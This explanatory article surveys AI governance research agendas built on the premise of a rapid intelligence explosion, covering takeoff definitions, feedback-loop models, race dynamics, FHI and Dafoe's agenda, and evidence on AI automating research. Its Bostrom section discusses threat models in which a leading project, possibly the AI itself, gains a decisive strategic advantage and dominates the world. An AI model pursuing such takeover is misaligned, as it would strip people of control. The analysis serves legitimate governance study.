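# AI governance research agendas that assume a rapid intelligence explosion

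## What an intelligence explosion is and how it shapes a research agenda

AI governance covers the rules, institutions and agreements people use to try to direct how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Some researchers in the field base their work on the expectation that AI systems will take over much of AI research, and that advances that would otherwise take years will then arrive within months. They call this an intelligence explosion. Expecting one changes what they study and how they answer even the questions that all governance researchers ask.

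One of those questions is who should oversee an AI company. At the present pace of progress, a government can answer it much as it did for banks and nuclear plants, by choosing an agency, demanding reports, sending inspectors, and amending the rules when they miss something. But if capabilities advance by a decade's worth of progress in one year, an inspector who visits quarterly will find two and a half years of progress each time, and an amendment that takes a year to pass will come ten years of progress late. The choice of agency then matters less than what is already in place when the acceleration begins: whether anyone from outside works inside the company with the power to stop a training run, whether the overseers rely on the company's own AI systems to understand what it is doing, and, if a government holds that power, who keeps it from using the systems for its own ends.

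Ten years of progress in one year is at the high end of what people in this field expect. In March 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, thought three years of progress in one year was most likely and ten years was possible, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Even at the slower rate, an inspector who visits every quarter would face nine months of progress between visits.

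### From Good's machine to the current definition

The mathematician Irving John Good introduced the idea in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (Scientific American,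 *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). People who quote this line tend to drop the proviso, which is close to what researchers now call alignment, making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

Good's argument leaves open how long each round of redesign takes and whether the gains shrink from round to round. Later writers added timescales. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains.

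The current definition of an intelligence explosion is based on the pace of AI progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceleration, driven by AI itself, in which advances that would otherwise take years take months or less. An explosion in this sense could begin before any machine surpasses people at everything, whereas Good's version requires such a machine first.

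It also leaves the boundary vague. Chan and colleagues admit in a note that they have no precise way to measure an explosion, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, call any particular cut-off fairly arbitrary. The two groups might classify the same event differently. If a company replaced its researchers with AI, and progress became five times faster and then stayed at that speed, Davidson and colleagues would allow the one-off jump to count. Chan and colleagues probably would not, because they require acceleration that sustains itself without more human labour or training compute (the computing power used to build a model). Anyone drafting a law that takes effect "when an intelligence explosion begins" will have to settle which events count.

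### Four claims to keep apart

People who expect an intelligence explosion often hold four beliefs: that powerful AI will come soon, that it will then improve very fast, that this improvement will lead to superintelligence, and that the rest of the world will change quickly as a result. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Timelines are estimates of when a given level of AI capability will arrive. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think it likely that AI will match the combined research effort of all human researchers within two decades, and possibly well within one. Someone could accept that estimate and still expect ordinary progress afterwards, or put the same milestone in 2060 and expect explosive progress in the months after it. Some disagreements over timelines are about definitions. AGI loosely means AI that matches skilled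 humans across most cognitive tasks, but MacAskill and Moorhouse set the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks. A lower threshold gives an earlier date.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Bostrom also had a moderate category, lasting months to years, and a slow one, lasting decades to centuries, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Davidson and colleagues now consider his fast takeoff very unlikely because computing power is limited, training a new leading model takes about three months, and even aggressive settings in a model of takeoff produce a process that lasts months. So a good deal of current work on "fast takeoff" concerns what Bostrom would have called a moderate one, and criticism of fast takeoff in his sense may not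 apply to it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) criticizes Bostrom's definition and a 2008 statement by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote of "weeks or less", and argues that empirical investigation needs time that no amount of intelligence can remove. This seems right as an objection to a takeoff lasting days or weeks, but as an objection to ten years of software progress in one year, it also depends on whether AI research experiments are slow enough to hold the pace down, which needs to be measured.

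A feedback loop can start and then die out before it leads to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including the Xerox researchers working on the next photocopier, so it technically started a loop of self-improvement in photocopiers, but the loop died out almost at once. AI could also become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which Chan and colleagues think would give society more time to respond.

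MacAskill and Moorhouse use a different term, technology explosion, for a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress as a whole. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold, nearly doubling every year, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. They expect AI to supply more than that. Chan and colleagues caution that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time.

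A fast takeoff would be hard to oversee if its effects outside AI laboratories came slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the acceleration could happen inside the laboratories before much economic deployment, so that outsiders would see little of it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar expectation when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively but disagreed about when, and those in academia were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The interviews were not a representative survey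 of the profession, since the interviewers invited 182 people and found some of them through their published work on this topic.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops through which AI can improve AI. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model, and the improved systems then look for further improvements. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and developers run better AI on the improved chips. In the chip-production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, and developers use the additional chips to train AI that designs better robots.

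They expect the loops to start in that order. Software comes first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies already have their own workflows and data. The later loops are harder to start because much chip expertise passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and progress in robotics has been slow. The software loop continues as the later ones start, so their effects combine. The three resulting kinds of intelligence explosion are named after how much of the AI technology stack each one needs. A software intelligence explosion needs only better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips.

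| Kind of explosion | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the US |
| AI-technology (software and chip design) | Many months, to print a new stock of chips | about 75% | about 18 | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip-supply countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
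| Full-stack (all three loops) | Years, to build factories | about 90% | about 23, using energy captured on Earth | Also mining, construction and energy; China and the Gulf states could take a large part |

Effective compute is raw computing power multiplied by efficiency gains, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The figures are Davidson and colleagues' rough guesses from March 2025. The percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

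Acceleration depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times AI software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Once AI does all the research, better software amounts to a larger research workforce. If r is above 1, that workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of the problems, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant, and if r is below 1, progress slows. In the slowing case, the first generation of automated researchers might produce a successor that performs twice as well, the next might manage only a factor of 1.5, and later gains would be smaller still. Estimates of r for AI software are uncertain, and much of the dispute over whether to expect a rapid intelligence explosion is about its value.

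Which actors a researcher should study depends on the kind of explosion they expect. In a software explosion, the central actors are a few American companies and whoever can inspect or command them. A full-stack explosion needs mines, power stations and building permits, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that it might favour authoritarian states able to expand industry quickly. They also describe a bumpy path, in which a software explosion stalls after a thousandfold gain, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and slower feedback loops take over later. In their view, strategists have given little thought to this path or to a gradual one with no software explosion.

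### From premise to research question

A governance research agenda describes a situation and lists the questions whose answers would help people act in it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) has both aims, and groups its questions under four scenarios for how states might respond to advanced AI. The possible questions are endless, so an agenda's description of the situation determines which ones it includes. Expecting an intelligence explosion affects this choice in five main ways, some of which depend on that expectation more than others.

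An intelligence explosion would leave little time to respond, so preparation has to come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last century at ten times its real pace. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response. His brother Robert later wrote that with only a day to decide, they would have taken a course "filled with far more risks". Human thought and official procedures do not speed up with the technology. The US drug regulator, for example, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and at tenfold speed five months of progress would happen in that time. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Researchers therefore look for whatever takes longest to build, such as legal safeguards or methods for verifying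 a treaty. This reasoning depends on takeoff speed, while timelines only determine how soon the work has to start.

An intelligence explosion may make a small lead decisive. If two developers are six months apart and progress is steady, the gap stays at six months of progress. If both reach a phase in which AI advances ten times faster, the same six months amounts to five years of progress at today's pace. Researchers call a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others a decisive strategic advantage. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into such an advantage, and that its rivals, seeing this coming, might strike first. They also acknowledge that capabilities spread, which could preserve the balance of power. The argument depends on AI having fast effects outside the laboratory as well as on a fast takeoff, because a lead in software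 does not otherwise give a state power over others.

AI could also replace the people whose cooperation now limits power. A ruler who wants to break the law needs soldiers and officials who will go along with it. If AI systems do their jobs, there may be nobody left to refuse an unlawful order. Several papers on Forethought's *Our research* page discuss this danger. It hardly depends on an intelligence explosion, since it would exist even if the replacement took thirty years, although a slower change would give legislatures more time to write rules for it.

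Early choices may last. Researchers call it lock-in when values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change. James Tillman of Forethought describes a modest version, in which the behaviour that companies choose for today's AI systems could carry over into far more capable ones through training data, company processes, user habits and public expectations. A fast takeoff makes this more likely because fewer people get the chance to revisit the choice in between. But upheaval also undoes old arrangements, so speed alone does not show that any particular choice will last.

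Finally, AI labour becomes abundant. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, assuming that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (word fragments) a day. The estimate divides this by 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day, which is about what models produced in runs of up to eight hours on one benchmark of AI research tasks. If the tokens per working day are off by a factor of ten either way, the result is between 2 and 200 million researchers. A governance researcher who expects such a workforce has to ask which studies can wait for it. A question that AI will answer cheaply in a few years deserves human effort now only if someone needs the answer sooner, or if the answer affects how that AI turns out.

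The main organisations in this area rely on different parts of the premise. Forethought studies how to navigate explosive AI progress, and assumes that the explosion would force many hard-to-reverse decisions besides those about alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the developments that force such decisions grand challenges. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which includes Barnett and Scher, assumes that AI will soon outperform human experts in every cognitive domain and that the default path probably ends in catastrophe, possibly extinction. MIRI therefore favours an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI development worldwide, leading to a Halt, an internationally coordinated stop to frontier AI activities. This argument depends on how capable AI eventually becomes, and would be nearly as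 strong if getting there took ten years instead of one. ControlAI, a campaigning group based in London, also treats superintelligence as an extinction risk and presses lawmakers to prohibit its development. The paper by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and his colleagues assumes the least, only that an explosion is possible and that the stakes justify preparing for one. Chan and his colleagues first ask for visibility into AI companies, because much of the data that could show whether an explosion is likely, or already under way, exists only there.

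## The first agendas at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began working out what governance questions superintelligence would raise years before capable AI systems existed. Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, at first for three years, and brought in philosophers, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists to study what FHI called big-picture questions for human civilization. When he published *Superintelligence* in 2014, computers could label photographs but not hold a sensible conversation. The researchers had no powerful system to study, so they supposed that someone was about to build one and asked what governments and companies would do to get it first, and what the winner could then do to everyone else. By 2018, these questions filled some fifty pages of *AI Governance*, a research agenda by the political scientist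 Allan Dafoe.

### From fast takeoff to a single dominant power

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a fast takeoff could end with one power in control of the world. If takeoff lasts only days, the project that starts first will almost certainly finish before a rival starts. That would give it a decisive strategic advantage, enough to "achieve complete world domination" (Bostrom, quoted by Dafoe). It would probably use the advantage to create a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government as well as a tyranny. If one is coming, the most important governance questions are who is likely to win (possibly the AI itself), what the winner will want, and how others can bind it beforehand.

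Whether the leader completes takeoff before any rival catches up depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and a takeoff of a few days would easily fit into that gap. But the first American satellite followed Sputnik by only about four months. A takeoff that lasts months, as Davidson and colleagues now expect, might not fit into such a gap, and Bostrom accepted that a slower takeoff could leave several projects in contention. Rivals can also catch up during the takeoff by stealing the work, hiring the people who did it, or reading their papers. Dafoe lists Robin Hanson, Paul Christiano, Katja Grace and Ben Goertzel among those who argued against rapid general progress in one place. He notes in their favour that progress in AI and in technology generally tends to be gradual,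 uneven and spread over many locations.

A leader who finishes alone still has to turn intelligence into power over others. The leader would need to build something that defeats rival states' nuclear submarines, for instance. Much depends on whether AI makes attack or defence easier. Dafoe reports a conjecture by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that narrow defensive systems will beat general AI because they are specialized. Dafoe answers that narrow offensive systems should then beat general AI too. If so, LeCun's point counts against a takeover by one general system, but narrow offensive systems could still be dangerous. This part of Bostrom's argument seems the hardest to assess because it depends on inventions that nobody has made.

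Even a decisive advantage might go unused. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not impose a world government. Bostrom argued that human leaders hold back in such cases for reasons that may not apply to an AI, such as aversion to risk and doubts about whether their own side will obey. This is plausible for an AI that acts on its own behalf, but weaker for a government with an obedient AI. Its leaders would no longer have to worry about disobedience, but they could still think the attempt too risky or wrong.

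### A model of the race

Anyone who believes Bostrom's argument has a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rival developers would give up to come first. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

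A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is close to 0, the teams are so evenly matched that risk-taking decides the race, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

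Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of races the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − s.

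Set µ = 1, so that dropping all precautions makes up for the largest possible gap in skill. Two teams with full enmity then choose s = 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at µ = 1:

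| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity and fewer teams make the race safer. More surprisingly, the race is safest in every case compared when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When all capabilities are public, a team leading by a margin Δ can keep its safety level no higher than Δ/e, because above that the runner-up would gain by taking fewer precautions. The winner of a close race therefore takes almost none. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks to compensate. Extra teams can then even reduce the danger if skill matters enough, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that had no need to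 take risks.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were in effect ignorant of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers today know much more about where they and their rivals stand, which puts them closer to the riskier cases in the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing the risk by building trust, merging projects, and favouring research in which taking risks gains little. They also considered having teams keep their capabilities secret, but warned that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

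The model does not include takeoff speed. A fast takeoff matters because it could make coming second very bad for the loser, which means a high e. If the runner-up could still sell a good product, or a state that came second could still defend itself, e would be lower and so would the danger. The model also assumes that safety only holds a team back. In *AI arms race*, a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, a reader objects that developers need some safety for their AI to be effective at all. This is right about ordinary reliability, and it would stop s from falling to zero, but it applies less to failures that appear only once a system is powerful. Dafoe asked whether the conclusion that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small is robust, and cited a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competitors race hardest when they are far apart. The percentages therefore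 illustrate how the incentives interact under one set of assumptions and are not forecasts.

### How open developers should be

Publication is one way rivals learn about each other. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argued that more openness would mostly be good for the world in the near term. Code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so releasing them lets more people use them. Over a somewhat longer period, a rule that forced every company to publish might reduce investment, because companies would lose the profits of exclusivity. Companies would still have some reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers who want to build a reputation. Bostrom judged faster progress beneficial on balance over both periods, even after considering autonomous weapons, surveillance and lost jobs.

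Bostrom's answer is different for the period around the arrival of advanced AI. Sharing code and scientific results helps other developers keep up with the leader, and in a close race a developer may be unable to win if it uses any safety method that slows it down or reduces performance. He thought it plausible that openness about safety measures and goals is good in both the short and the long run, and he favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. Openness about code, science and possibly capabilities is harder to judge, because it tightens the race but also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits. The judgement may depend on whose welfare counts. People alive today gain if the benefits come sooner, but someone who gives future generations equal weight should accept a long delay for a small reduction in the risk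 of catastrophe.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued from the same premise that the company should become less open as AI came closer. In a message that Willison (2024) reproduced, he reasoned that if a hard takeoff occurs and unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, releasing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He thought sharing was still useful for recruitment. A company with purely commercial reasons for secrecy could make the same argument, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two motives apart.

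These results are in some tension with the visibility into AI companies that Chan and colleagues want. An inspector who reports privately to a government does not have to tell one developer how far ahead another is. A treaty between rival states is harder, because each side needs evidence about the other's work.

### Dafoe's agenda of 2018

Dafoe divided AI governance into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a city. The technical landscape, like the price and strength of steel, covers how AI progress depends on computing power, talent and data, and how much safety costs at each stage of development. AI politics, like the conflicting aims of developers, residents and businesses, covers whether surveillance and autonomous weapons will make totalitarian rule more durable, when a state would take control of AI research, and what could start or end an international race. Ideal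 governance, like the master plan, covers which institutions people would build if they could cooperate, and whose values those institutions should serve. Dafoe called this the least developed part of the agenda. In slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he added a fourth cluster, policy, for turning long-term goals into near-term actions.

Dafoe described four kinds of international body that could end a race, each stronger than the last. The weakest would only write safety standards. The second would also verify compliance and authorize sanctions, a role he compared to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The third could enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology. He thought cooperation on AI would be harder than in other domains in several respects, including agreeing on what compliance means and checking it quickly.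 Writing four years before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, he was encouraged that relations between China and the West were cooperative compared with earlier arms races.

On values, Dafoe drew on *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), which he wrote with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn. They listed things that policy should aim for and that matter especially in a world with superintelligence:

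- fast progress, AI safety, the ability to stabilize the world if conditions require it, and little turbulence
- benefits for everyone, magnanimity, and continuity
- thinking from first principles, wisdom, speed and decisiveness, and adaptability

Security and autonomy conflict here, because preventing a catastrophe might require extensive surveillance or central control. Dafoe also borrowed an argument for acting early. Nobody yet knows who will own the wealth from advanced AI, so people may agree now to share it but would refuse later. The argument also applies if progress is slow, as long as the winners are still uncertain. A fast takeoff strengthens the demand for speed and decisiveness more than any other item.

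The agenda depended only partly on a fast takeoff. Dafoe first asked whether progress would be rapid and broad, because if most capabilities arrived together, his questions about their order would be largely pointless. He left the answer open. He listed recursive self-improvement as one of several possible causes of a jump, along with a surge of investment or a new algorithm that suddenly put idle computing power to use. His central concept was transformative AI, meaning AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, and such changes could take decades. But he opened with an urgent scenario in which a laboratory concludes that a big push could produce superhuman abilities in strategic fields within 6 to 24 months. He also wrote that the questions about domestic politics, including unemployment and inequality, matter less if AGI comes within ten years. The abstract of a Stanford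 talk, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, describes the work as having an "unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline".

### The institute's closure and the later agendas

According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy imposed a freeze on the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. It cites "increasing administrative headwinds" but does not say why the faculty acted. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* quotes a final report in which Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, describes "gradual suffocation" by the faculty. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, Sandberg also concedes in the report that the institute may have needed to put more effort into university politics. These accounts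 give only the institute's side. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Dafoe wrote his agenda, began within the institute and later became independent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Dafoe's agenda to illustrate that AI governance had not been concerned only with misalignment. The agenda supports their point well because it names four catastrophic risks: misaligned superhuman AI, durable totalitarianism, war between great powers, and competition that forces everyone to sacrifice their values to keep up. All four have counterparts among the grand challenges that MacAskill and Moorhouse list in 2025: AI takeover, concentrated power, destructive technologies, and new competitive pressures. Dafoe also noted that autonomous weapons could let a dictator do without the consent of soldiers, a concern that is now central to research on coups.

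MacAskill and Moorhouse give space governance and digital minds their own headings, which Dafoe did not, although Bostrom and Carl Shulman had written about digital minds at FHI by 2022. Job losses and economic nationalism each have a section in Dafoe's agenda but no separate heading in MacAskill and Moorhouse's list. This fits Dafoe's view that such questions matter less when AGI is near, but anyone who expects slower change has reason to include them. *Advanced AI governance*, a later literature review, still begins with the technical landscape, timelines and possible trajectories, much as Dafoe did. Forethought's researchers treat rapid progress as likely enough to plan around, whereas Dafoe had made it the first question to investigate.

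## How strong the evidence for an intelligence explosion is

When Dafoe asked whether AI progress would be rapid, he had little besides general arguments. Researchers now write the feedback loop as an equation and try to measure its terms, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. The results suggest that an intelligence explosion is possible, but its probability remains very uncertain, mostly because nobody has good measurements of the returns to research effort or of how much computing power experiments need.

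### The feedback loop as an equation

Chan and colleagues model the software loop in a company where AI systems do all the AI research and the stock of chips stays the same. Their equation comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. λ measures how much adding researchers who work at the same time speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work.

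Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Chan and colleagues assume the same proportion if the software makes researchers more capable instead of more numerous, but admit that this is questionable. Substituting for E gives dA/dt = cA<sup>1+λ−β</sup>, where c is a constant, and dividing by A gives a growth rate of cA<sup>λ−β</sup>. This rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

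If there is no penalty for parallel work, so that λ = 1 and β = 1/r, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>1−1/r</sup>. At r = 1.5 the multiplier is 1.26, so each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last. If the first took 12 months, the next two would take 9.5 and 7.6 months. At r = 0.8 each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last, so the three would take 12, 14.3 and 17 months.

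Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01 across the three, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, and by the end progress would be more than ten times faster than today.

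A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated work among the things that slow research down. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives λ as at most 1 in the standard version of the model. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. With λ at 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use for research in the whole economy, it takes about 30 months. The date of the speed-up is therefore uncertain even if r is right, though 30 months is still fast by the standards of legislation.

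The estimates of r may well be wrong. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them include values below 1, at which the loop would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Their data also come from years in which developers were adding computing power very quickly. Some apparent software improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, pay off only at large scale. Chan and colleagues therefore expect r to be lower when the stock of chips doesn't grow.

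Other omissions could mean that r is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they assume that more researchers can substitute for better ones, although a very large group of mediocre researchers may never do what one exceptional researcher can. The estimates also concern efficiency in training a model, while the size of the automated workforce depends most directly on efficiency in running one. Economists have tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates to which Chan and colleagues apply them. Whatever r is at the start, it must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits.

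### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues consider four frictions, and r accounts for only one of them, diminishing returns. The loop could also run short of computing power or data, get stuck on tasks that AI cannot do, or be delayed by slow steps such as training runs.

Computing power seems the most serious of these. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If the workforce grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of the researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

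The limited data available suggest that a software intelligence explosion cannot happen if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms alone do not remove this constraint, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest runs by the same proportion. However, nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. They might, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. But developers already predict the performance of large models from small ones, and automated researchers might find better ways to do this.

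Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use companies' responses to changes in relative prices to measure how well research labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would be rough but better than the present evidence.

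Data may be less of an obstacle for AI research than for other work. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers now have models generate many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method also suits AI research, since an AI system can change a training method, run it and measure the result, whereas a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow. Cunningham and colleagues therefore describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at finding algorithmic improvements and at similar tasks with checkable answers, but not at most paid work.

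Even a few hard-to-automate tasks would limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, the project would go only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains in efficiency, which supply more AI labour for the tasks AI can already do, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Because research needs all of its tasks done, extra labour on the automated ones helps less and less unless the human share also shrinks. The paper's model leaves out the need for experiments, so it cannot settle the dispute over computing power.

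Partial automation could also produce a short burst of progress, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power needed for that process, the total would fall by only half. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes the bottlenecks, but the model covers research on hardware as well as software, so it gives only indirect support to an explosion from software alone. No one has data on which tasks will stay hard.

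Training runs are the main slow step, since they can take three months or more. This is hard to reconcile with the 17-month calculation, in which the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. Developers might avoid this problem by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by shortening the run with more efficient methods, but it is unclear how much either approach can help.

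Ord examines this problem mathematically, using "generation time" for the time needed to go once around the loop. In a simple 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many rounds fit into four years and capability becomes infinite. If the generation time can never fall below, say, a month, at most 12 rounds fit into a year, and capability stays finite however large the gain from each round.

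Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case, which Ord's argument makes very unlikely. The argument counts much less against an explosion in the sense of years of progress within months. Each round can bring a larger gain than the one before, so growth can be faster than exponential even if the rounds never get shorter. Growth through larger jumps between models might be worse for governance in one respect, because, as Ord points out, it would give society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones.

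### How much AI research AI now does

The figures on automation come mostly from the companies themselves. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues collect the following:

| Measure | Result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic, about itself |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic, about itself |
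| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About eight times higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2024 | Anthropic, about itself |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026 | OpenAI, about itself |
| Productivity gain from using AI | 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers; about 4 times in Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview | The workers themselves, surveyed by METR and Anthropic |
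| Length of tasks that AI can complete | Doubling about every 7 months at first, and about every 3 months since 2024 | METR, from its own tests |

All of these measures point upwards, but they differ a good deal in what they show about research. A company can merge eight times as many lines of code without making eight times as much progress, because AI may write longer code or code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. The 26% figure is more relevant because it concerns whole pieces of work. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which outsiders cannot check at present, and a company that sells AI has an interest in impressive numbers. Chan and colleagues' paper is not fully independent of the companies either, because Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote it with many academics.

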